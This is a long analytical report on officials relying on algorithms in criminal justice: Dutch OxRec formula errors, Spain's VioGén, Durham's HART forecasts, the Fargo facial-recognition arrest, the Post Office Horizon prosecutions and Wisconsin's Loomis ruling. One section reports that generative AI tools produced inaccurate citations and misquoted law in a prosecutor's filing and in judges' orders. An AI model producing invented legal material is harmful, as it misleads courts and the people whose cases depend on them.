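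The recalculated scores are also imperfect because information about a family can change as a case develops, for example when the county identifies a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations added facts that raised the recalculated score, workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the database fault did.

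The paper offers several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still open the county's records, where the correct history appeared. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse. The screen showed only a score, without the data behind it. Showing that data might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have decided they didn't need to check the original records.

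### Three defects in a Dutch probation tool

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on a person's circumstances, the risk of a new offence, and conditions that could reduce it, such as treatment or an alcohol ban. For this work they must complete OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which they used about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. An officer answers 13 questions about factors such as age, earlier violence, income and drug use. OxRec then gives the probability of any new offence and of a violent one. A probability of any offence within two years counts as low risk if it is below 30 per cent and high risk if it is 50 per cent or more. For violence, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

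The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined OxRec's source code for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026. It found three defects, all present since the probation service adopted the tool in 2018.

In the first error, the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for people who had been in detention on people who had not, and vice versa. It therefore reported too low a risk for people who had been detained and too high a risk for those who hadn't.

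The second defect was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as never detained. By luck, this cancelled the first defect for that group. The software assigned them the formula for people never detained, but because the two formulas were swapped, they got the correct one for detainees. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The third error was a wrong number in the formula for general reoffending. Drug problems should have added 0.571 to a person's total, but the software added 0.512. In this kind of model, the difference makes the predicted rate of reoffending about 6 per cent too low for people with drug problems. Someone whose displayed probability was 40 per cent should have had about 42 per cent. An error of this size matters only for scores near a cut-off, whereas the swap could change a score by a large amount.

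The probation service had also left out two facts that the original formula used: migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination. Instead of re-estimating the formula without it, the service gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the points for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one. The software assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, so people who did got scores that were too low.

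The formula was public throughout, and the developer's website explains the questions. Publication made it possible to find the errors, but for seven years apparently nobody tested the software enough to find them.

### What the 21 per cent refers to

To estimate how much these problems mattered, the Inspectorate created every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. For each one it calculated the risk twice, once with the intended formula and once as the probation service's software did it, including the two missing facts. It then checked whether the category changed:

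| Category from the faulty software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

"Correct" here means what OxRec should have shown, even if that prediction turned out to be wrong. The tool's AUC was 0.68 in a Dutch validation study, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

The simulation used hypothetical people and gave a rare combination of answers the same weight as a common one. If a tool had ten possible profiles and put two of them in the wrong category, this method would give an error rate of 20 per cent. But the true rate would be 2 per cent if only one real person in 50 matched either of those two profiles, and 50 per cent if half did. The Inspectorate did not check which real cases the faults had affected.

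For the same reason, it is unclear whether the tool mostly underestimated risk in practice. In the simulation, it underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. But OxRec's question about detention has four possible answers, and three of them are periods of six months or more. If each answer appeared equally often, three quarters of the simulated people had been detained for at least six months, and this is the group whose scores the swap lowered. Probation officers assess many suspects and offenders who have never been detained, so scores that were too high may have been more common in their real caseload than the simulation suggests.

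The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives a larger figure, stating that the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* makes the same claim in Dutch. In the simulation, about 21 per cent of combinations had the wrong category for general reoffending and about 6 per cent for violence. The share with at least one error would therefore be between 21 and 27 per cent, depending on how many combinations were wrong on both. "A quarter" may refer to that share, or it may be a loose rounding of 21. Either way, the simulation did not measure how often the advice officers actually gave was wrong.

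### Training officers to distrust themselves

The Dutch probation service states that "there is always meaningful human intervention" in its entry for *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the government's Algorithm Register, last changed in December 2025. According to the service, officers first investigate the person's life and then compare their own view with the score, and research it commissioned showed that staff work this way.

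The Inspectorate was less convinced. Training materials told officers that OxRec only supports their judgement and that they may depart from its results. But a podcast from the service's training academy told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. This seems too harsh, since even the lay participants in Grgić-Hlača's experiment predicted reoffending correctly 60 per cent of the time without help. Officers who believed the podcast were deferring to software that used the wrong formula.

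The podcast also suggested that when OxRec rates someone as low-risk but the officer thinks the risk is medium, the officer should check whether the percentage is a point or two from the medium category and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. The Inspectorate reads this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result, but it could also mean that an officer may reasonably stay with "medium" if the score is 29 per cent. In both readings, the officer resolves the disagreement by rechecking the score rather than the person's file.

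The software added to the pressure. It automatically put the percentage and category into the officer's report. It also asked for a final judgement immediately after showing them, an order that makes anchoring more likely. An officer who disagreed had to explain why. The screen didn't show how much each answer had contributed, so an officer surprised by a high score couldn't easily find its cause.

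Five officers told the Inspectorate how they used OxRec. Some said that it counted as much as their own assessment, that it meant they had to think and explain less, and that it could decide a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. Five interviews are too few to establish which practice is typical.

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases, but nobody knows how many would have matched if the officers hadn't seen it. In Dane County, commissioners who hadn't seen the PSA's recommendation still agreed with it almost 70 per cent of the time. In 2021, researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history were the strongest influences on officers' overall judgements, though they did not consider the score decisive. For judgements about violence, the score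 was the strongest influence. Because OxRec and the officers use some of the same facts, a strong statistical link doesn't prove that the score changed the officers' minds.

Agreement was higher still, at 82.1 per cent, for three other tools that the officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Officers who use these tools take a course of about six months and can see the points for each answer. So better training doesn't necessarily lead to more overrides, and it shouldn't if the tools are right. But the tools show only a risk category, and *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* notes that one of them labels a risk of 19.6 per cent "high", while OxRec would label the same risk of general reoffending "low". An officer who uses both tools could easily misread the label.

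### Suspension and the missing measurement

The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec's results. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so there may be more. The Inspectorate did not measure whether the faulty scores had changed officers' advice, or whether that advice had changed any sentence.

According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), Jessica Westerik, a director of the probation service, could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the tool, but she thought the likelihood "very low". She may be right, since officers and judges also consider many other factors, but no measurement supports her estimate.

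The Inspectorate had told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the suspension. State Secretary Van Bruggen, answering parliamentary questions, said that the service needed time to prepare new working methods and that stopping earlier had not seemed possible (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026).

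Officers now assess risk without OxRec and have a colleague check their work, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The ministry wants to bring the tool back once the service has verified all the software and made the other improvements, including a review of two questions, on income and neighbourhood, that may stand in for ethnic origin. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck had warned about the neighbourhood question in 2020, and the service had taken no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. Lawyers disagree about whether OxRec counts as artificial intelligence under the EU's AI Act, the subject of *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

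The government maintains that nobody can establish afterwards whether the errors led to different advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed. That is true of any one case, but researchers could still estimate the average effect. When the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, the scores for people with the same answers changed overnight. Researchers could compare officers' final judgements on such people shortly before and after the repair. If the judgements changed with the scores, officers had been relying on the scores, and the size of the change would show how much. Only the few months before the suspension would be usable, but with more than 3,000 assessments a month, the sample would be large.

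### Spain's one-way override

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level, originally one of five from "not detected" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it.

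According to a 2014 study, officers kept the system's level in 95 per cent of cases. It is hard to tell how much of this is deference, because officers can raise the level but not lower it. Suppose they think the level is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, too low in half of them and too high in the other half. The records would show 95 per cent agreement even if officers corrected every level they thought was too low.

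The rule makes sense because a level that is too low can lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high mostly wastes police time. Under the same rule, officers could have raised every low score that preceded a killing. The New York Times reported in 2024 that 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after being assessed by VioGén. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. One of them was Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of broken furniture. She received a low rating, and he stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

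The ratings could still have been useful even though more than half of the victims in the review had low ones. For example, police might give low ratings to 90,000 women, of whom nine are killed, and higher ratings to 10,000 women, of whom seven are killed. The low-rated women would make up 56 per cent of the deaths, as in the judicial review, although the risk would be seven times as high in the other group. Protection may also save some of the women with high ratings, which makes the groups harder to compare. To find over-reliance, an auditor would have to read the files and count how many contained warnings that should have led the officer to raise the rating.

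The New York Times also reported that VioGén had helped police protect women and had reduced repeat attacks overall. This could be true even if officers defer too much to its scores. But women in the system receive police protection as well as a score, so a fall in repeat attacks can't show how much the score contributed, or whether officers would have prevented more attacks by questioning it more often.

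Outsiders have had less access to VioGén than the Dutch Inspectorate had to OxRec. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, had to base its 2022 audit on public information and interviews instead of the system's internal data. In 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the misleading "not detected" level. Officers can therefore no longer tell a woman who has reported violence that the system found no risk, but the change gives them no new reason to question a level of "low".

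The Basque Country's police use a different questionnaire, the EPV-R, to predict severe violence against a partner. Its results have also gone to judges since 2010. In *Judging the Algorithm* (2024), Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García-Marcos draw on a judge's experience with the tool and argue that judges see its output without enough training to interpret it. A judge without that training relies on the police officer both for the answers on the form and to raise any doubts about the result.

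### Why some officials could catch the errors

The three systems had different rules for departing from a score, and officials agreed with them to different degrees:

| | To depart from the tool | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case | 66% of cases with that label |
| Netherlands (OxRec) | Reasons in the report | 78% |
| Spain (VioGén) | Officers could only raise the level | 95% |

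The figures in the last column can't be used to rank over-reliance, because the Allegheny figure covers only the cases with the highest scores and the Spanish one leaves out disagreements that officers had no way to record. The table does suggest that obstacles to overriding a tool don't always prevent it. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close "mandatory" cases, but they still closed a third of them.

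Access to other information seems more important, but only if it can reveal the kind of error that occurred. The fault in Allegheny affected the facts that went into the score. A worker who saw three earlier welfare cases in the county's records had direct evidence that something was missing, or could judge the family by those records. Dutch probation officers may have known even more about each person, because they interviewed them and people around them. But the officers were entering correct facts into a wrong formula, and nothing in a person's file could reveal that. They could notice only that a score seemed odd, and they had been trained not to trust that impression. Software testing is a better way to find a swapped formula than relying on probation officers to be more alert.

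Having worked without the tool probably helped workers in Allegheny, though the study had no new workers to compare them with. It may also have helped some Dutch officers, but OxRec had been compulsory since 2018, so officers hired later had never done the job without it. They are doing so now, while OxRec is suspended. If it returns, the service could compare their judgements with those of officers who join afterwards.

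Feedback is the hardest condition to provide. Dutch officers often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend. The service saw OxRec as a partial remedy, because it let officers compare their own judgement with the record of similar people. But because the formulas were swapped, an officer who learned from the comparison would gradually have come to underestimate the risk of former detainees reoffending, and would then have agreed with the faulty scores more often.

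## Models and computer evidence in arrest and charging decisions

Researchers know much less about how models affect charging than about how they affect bail or sentencing. Judges rule in open court and leave records that researchers can study. A prosecutor who drops a case, or offers treatment instead of a trial, rarely has to justify the choice to a court, and most prosecutors' offices don't release their data. Researchers have studied only one tool at this stage in any depth, and it belonged to a British police force. Most of the other evidence comes from reports of cases that went wrong.

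### A forecast at the police station

In England and Wales, a police custody officer decides after an arrest whether to hold, bail, prosecute or divert the suspect. In 2016 Durham Constabulary, a force in the north-east of England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help its officers make this decision. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that a "moderate" forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that aims to reduce reoffending. People with a "high" forecast couldn't join. Those who completed Checkpoint avoided prosecution, so if Durham's officers had arrested the man with the stolen car, HART could have affected whether he went to court.

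*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) gives the most detailed account of how HART worked. Urwin worked for the force, which had built the tool with her thesis supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge, so the thesis was not an outside evaluation.

Barnes built HART from records of about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, with 34 facts about each. HART is a random forest of 509 decision trees. Each tree sorts suspects through a series of questions, such as whether they are under 20, until it reaches a forecast of high, moderate or low risk. The software builds every tree from a random sample of the past cases and a random selection of the facts, so the trees make different mistakes. HART's forecast for a new suspect is the most common forecast among the 509 trees. "High" means a new serious offence within two years,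 such as robbery, wounding or a sexual offence. "Moderate" means only lesser offences in that time, and "low" means no new offence.

The vote can be very close. One suspect in Urwin's case studies got 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so the forecast was low. Police later charged the suspect with grievous bodily harm and arson with intent to endanger life. A court acquitted the suspect, but Urwin still counts the case among HART's worst errors. Urwin also includes a suspect who got 454 votes for low risk and was later arrested for rape, though police took no further action. HART's accuracy figures therefore depend partly on unproven accusations.

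Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, count more than 4.2 million decision points in the model, or over 8,000 per tree. These would take a very long time to understand, even if the force published them. Showing officers the vote count would be much simpler, and would at least let them distinguish a forecast with 454 votes from one with 198.

### Building in caution

Durham considered a low forecast for someone who then commits a serious offence to be the worst possible error. Barnes built the forest to make this error rare, at the price of more false alarms. Urwin tested the result on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which Barnes had not used to build the model. Per 1,000 events, her figures come to:

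| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART was right in 628 of every 1,000 cases. It overestimated the risk in 258 and underestimated it in 114, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1.

Urwin concludes that Durham could be 98 per cent sure of avoiding the worst case if officers followed HART, because only seven of the 305 people with a low forecast went on to commit a serious offence. But that figure leaves out people with a moderate forecast, the group eligible for Checkpoint. Of these 510 people, 49 went on to commit a serious offence, which is nearly 10 per cent and about twice the share that Barnes's original data had suggested. HART put only 53 per cent of the people who committed serious offences in the high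 group, compared with an expected 73 per cent. Urwin points out that recorded violence and sexual offences were rising at the time, so HART's forecasts were based on a period when somewhat fewer were recorded.

Of the 185 people forecast to be high risk, 100 committed only lesser offences, so a perfect forecast would have made them eligible for Checkpoint. If the programme reduces reoffending, excluding people like them would cause some of the crime that Durham wanted to prevent.

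### Postcodes and police suspicions

Most of the 34 facts HART used concerned a suspect's criminal history. The others included age, gender, postcode and the number of intelligence reports that police had filed about the person. HART counted these reports whether or not they were true. In the 2013 data, people with a high forecast averaged 71 reports each, and people with a low forecast averaged fewer than two. If more reports tend to raise the forecast, as those averages suggest, officers who keep filing reports on someone they suspect will eventually see a forecast that seems to confirm their suspicion.

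Two of the facts came from the suspect's postcode. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a warning from HART's developers that this could create a feedback loop. If police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they arrest more people there, and those arrests make the same postcodes look even riskier when someone rebuilds the model.

The campaign group also found that one of the postcode inputs came from Mosaic, a marketing database from the credit-reference company Experian. Mosaic sorted British households into 66 types, such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Experian told the BBC that it drew largely on surveys and public data and tried to avoid stereotypes (*Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*). According to Big Brother Watch (2019), Durham stopped using Mosaic less than three weeks after the group published its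 findings in 2018. This removed the most offensive input, but the feedback loop remained because any postcode input can cause it.

HART used only Durham's own records, so a suspect with a long record elsewhere could look like a first-time offender. In two of Urwin's nine case studies, the Police National Computer held criminal history that HART lacked. An officer who found such a record would have a good reason to override a low forecast.

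### What officers would have forecast

For seven weeks in 2016, Durham's custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. They predicted whether police in the area would arrest each suspect again within two years and whether any new offence would be serious. Urwin compared their predictions with HART's in 888 cases.

HART and the officers agreed in 56 per cent of cases. Both chose "moderate" more than half the time, so they would have agreed in about 45 per cent of cases if they had picked categories at random in the same proportions. They differed most on the high category, which HART used for 15 per cent of suspects and officers for 6 per cent. When HART forecast high, officers did so only about one time in ten. In Urwin's sample, officers forecast low slightly more often than HART did, although Oswald and colleagues write that officers avoided both extremes.

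If the officers had followed every HART forecast, they would have changed their minds in 44 per cent of cases. They didn't see the forecasts, however, so the results don't show whether they would have deferred to them.

Barnes later checked both sets of forecasts against what suspects did over two years. HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and officers 52.2 per cent, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Random guessing among the three categories would be right only a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials is wrong when it says, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, that HART's figure is no better than flipping a coin. Forecasting "moderate" for everybody is a tougher comparison, and would have been right in 48 per cent of the 2013 cases. If suspects' behaviour was similar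 in the later data, neither HART nor the officers did much better than that. Overall accuracy is also an odd test of HART, because its designers deliberately made it overcautious.

Thompson also reports that HART rated as high-risk 89.8 per cent of the people who later committed a serious offence, and that officers did so for 81.2 per cent. The officers' figure is hard to believe, because if they still forecast "high" for about 6 per cent of suspects, and about 12 per cent committed a serious offence, they could have identified at most around half of those who did. Perhaps the percentages measure something else, or officers became much more willing to forecast "high" after the first few weeks.

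Durham says it stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping the model up to date and meeting ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. Fair Trials, which obtained its figures through a freedom of information request, says the tool was in use until 2021 and assessed 12,200 people. The force has not released figures on how many of them joined Checkpoint or faced prosecution. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether officers followed the forecasts or whether HART changed any charging decisions.

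### Models in prosecutors' offices

A forecast like those prosecutors used in Chicago and New York can reasonably help an office assign its most experienced lawyers, but it is not evidence that a suspect committed the crime. A prosecutor who misses this distinction may charge a weak case because the suspect seems dangerous. Heavier charges can also lead to more convictions, which raise the person's score on a tool such as the PSA. There is little public evidence on whether either of these has happened.

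San Francisco's race-masking algorithm hides names, descriptions and other details in a police report that could reveal race, and the prosecutor makes a provisional charging decision from what remains. The prosecutor then reads the full report and has to explain any change to the decision. The algorithm produces no score to over-trust, though it may miss some of these details. The procedure also records the prosecutor's decision before and after they see the full report. A similar before-and-after record would be very useful for studying risk scores.

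### A photo on a fake ID

Unlike HART, which made forecasts about future crimes, facial recognition software helps police find out who committed a past crime, so a check can often show whether the suspect is the right person.

Facial recognition software compares a photo with a large collection and returns the faces that look most similar. If the collection covers 100 million people and the software wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, a single search could return about 100 strangers. Police therefore need other evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance. A witness's choice of the same person from a set of photos is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose that person for looking like the culprit.

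In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo's police ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI's software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee. West Fargo's police shared the result with Fargo's police, who had asked for it.

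The photo on a fake ID may not show the person who uses it, so even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card. The software may have identified the photo correctly, although press reports call this a false match. If it did, the mistake was in what detectives inferred from the match. Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance photos, which did show the thief. Then-police chief Dave Zibolski did not learn that this was untrue until March 2026, eight months after the arrest, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He then sent the surveillance photos to the state database, which he said detectives should have done at the start.

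Lipps's lawyers say that the police skipped other checks too. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports their claim that Lipps's face, build and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance footage. No witness from the banks had identified her, and no record put her in North Dakota, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The lawyers' complaint also says that Detective Lucas Heck never looked at her travel or financial records. These are allegations, and the city denies that Heck relied on the match alone.

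Other officials could have stopped the case. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports Zibolski's statement that the state's attorney's office, the local prosecutor, reviewed the case before the charges. If the file presented the match as an identification, as the complaint alleges, a prosecutor could not easily have seen how weak the evidence was without asking which photo West Fargo had used in its search.

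US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, for part of that time on unrelated probation violations as well. She says nobody interviewed her there. After her transfer to North Dakota, she couldn't pay the $100,000 bail. Her public defender then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges, and she left jail on 24 December.

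A facial recognition match should be checked against independent evidence. The bank records were such evidence, because where a person uses her bank card does not depend on whether she looks like a thief. Investigators could have looked for these records before seeking a warrant.

Zibolski responded with five rules. Only criminal investigators may use facial recognition, a unit commander must approve each use, searches must go through state or federal agencies, detectives may not use another department's system, and the commander must track every submission. A commander might have noticed that the search used the wrong photo. But none of the rules, as Prairie Public lists them, requires independent evidence before detectives seek a warrant. If detectives had sent the same ID photo to the state database and received the same match, they could have made the same mistake.

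The court dismissed the charges against Lipps without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring them again. One of her lawyers, Dane DeKrey, told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that the authorities had never formally cleared her. Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. In its reply, the city acknowledged that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has asked the court to dismiss the suit.

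### The Post Office and its accounting software

British prosecutors made a similar mistake for more than a decade with Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, although it was not a predictive model. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the alleged victim also decided whether the evidence was good enough to charge someone.

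Horizon had faults that could create shortfalls where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the Law Gazette, though some sources give that figure for prosecutions. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and put the number eligible for compensation at about 10,000.

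A change in the law made it harder for defendants to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, partly because sound prosecutions might fail on this technicality. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster therefore had to find evidence of a fault in software that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled.

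A court needs to know how often a shortfall comes from a software fault. The presumption seems reasonable if most computers work most of the time, but general reliability doesn't provide that figure, because prosecutors pick branches that show a shortfall, not branches at random. Suppose that 10,000 branches use the software, and that in one year 50 show a large shortfall because of theft and another 50 because of a fault. If all 100 subpostmasters are prosecuted, half of them are innocent, even though the software works properly in 99.5 per cent of branches.

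The Ministry of Justice, however, attributes the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing. Those failures mattered, and an organisation prepared to hide faults might also have wrongly vouched for its computers under the old rule. But that rule would have made the Post Office address Horizon's reliability in each contested case, even when the defendant did not know what to ask for.

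Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the ministry opened a 12-week call for evidence on it, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). One difficulty is defining computer evidence. The ministry suggested that text messages and social media posts might need different treatment from evidence that software generates, and it worried that requiring extra proof could slow down cases. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent change and points to a fault in the courts' own software that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

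The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when the House of Lords discussed changing it through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Beamish asked the minister to change the civil rules too and called the position an "absurdity", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

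A new rule of evidence would apply mainly at trial, but many wrong computer outputs cause harm before then. Lipps spent five months in jail without a trial, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty. To protect people like them, prosecutors would have to test a computer's output before using it to charge anyone.

### Filings and orders with invented material

Generative AI creates a different problem because its text can look like finished legal work. In late 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare a court filing with an inaccurate citation. The office withdrew the filing. Defence lawyers pointed to mistakes in several of the office's other filings, but the office did not accept that AI had caused them.

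Judges' chambers have made the same kind of mistake. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi explained how they had issued orders with serious errors. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both chambers issued the drafts before the usual checks. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law at issue. Both cases were civil, so nobody went to jail because of the errors.

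A lawyer can verify a citation in minutes, unlike a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. These mistakes therefore look like weak automation bias, a failure to check. They came to light because opposing lawyers had a reason to check. A defendant who has no lawyer, or who pleads guilty within days, may have nobody to check.

### Matches that police checked and dropped

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, says there are at least 16 known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The count doesn't measure how often police rely too much on matches, because nobody has a reliable figure for how many matches there were or how many officers checked and dropped. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be a rate of 1.6 per cent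 if officers pursued 1,000 matches, but 0.016 per cent if they pursued 100,000.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 16. Lipps could prove where she had been, but someone who lived near the banks and paid in cash might not have been able to. Some defendants never learn that police used the software. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says officers sometimes avoid making notes about it.

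In the Lipps case, West Fargo's detectives had the same match as Fargo's but did not act on it. They decided that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone and sent nothing about Lipps to the prosecutor. If Fargo's detectives had decided the same, neither Lipps nor anyone who counts wrongful arrests would have heard of the search.

Fargo's unit commanders now have to track every facial recognition submission. If they also recorded what detectives did with each result and what other evidence the detectives found, the department could work out how often its officers drop a weak match. Prosecutors could similarly record which charges began with a computer's output, including charges they declined to bring.

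## Legal rules on how far an official may rely on a score

In Wisconsin, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when sentencing someone, as long as the score doesn't determine the sentence. In Louisiana, a score alone can stop a prisoner from applying for parole. European rules allow scores but require a person to have real power over the outcome.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016, arose from a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

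Loomis's background report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence was or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a reason for the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his record under supervision, and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

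Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. The first was that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers, and could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading. The court's answer covers the inputs but not the formula, and Glenn Rodríguez's case in New York showed that a defendant may need to check both.

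The judges also knew little about how COMPAS worked. David Thompson, an expert witness, testified that a sentencing court doesn't know which state's population the tool compares a defendant with. According to Justice Shirley Abrahamson, the supreme court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool.

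Loomis's second complaint was that COMPAS predicts from group data, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that a sentence would raise a constitutional problem if the score were the determinative factor, but thought a score could help a judge who also weighed other facts. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. Judges also reason from group data when they think that people with long records tend to reoffend, so the complaint is strongest where a tool leaves out something important about the defendant.

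Loomis's third complaint was about gender: he believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. If the state was right, the comparison may have helped him, because men reoffend more often on average and the same raw score would rank lower among men than among everyone. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on his gender. He had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether one would succeed.

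### What Wisconsin judges may do with a score

The court upheld the sentence but set three limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Finally, the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

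These limits are hard to reconcile with one of the uses the court approved, diverting low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose a judge would normally imprison ten people for similar crimes, but diverts the four with low scores. The scores have then determined who goes to prison, even if the judge never treated a high score as a reason for prison. The limits would make more sense if they barred only that reasoning. But Judge Horne had cited Loomis's high scores when he ruled out probation, and the court let that stand.

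Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the line in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, which she defined as depending on it. By her definition, a judge who would have given probation if not for the score has relied on it. The test is clear in principle, but an appeals court has no direct way to apply it.

The court also required a written notice in every background report with a COMPAS score. The notice must set out the three limits and five cautions:

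- The owner of COMPAS has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Tools also need regular updating as populations change.
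- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

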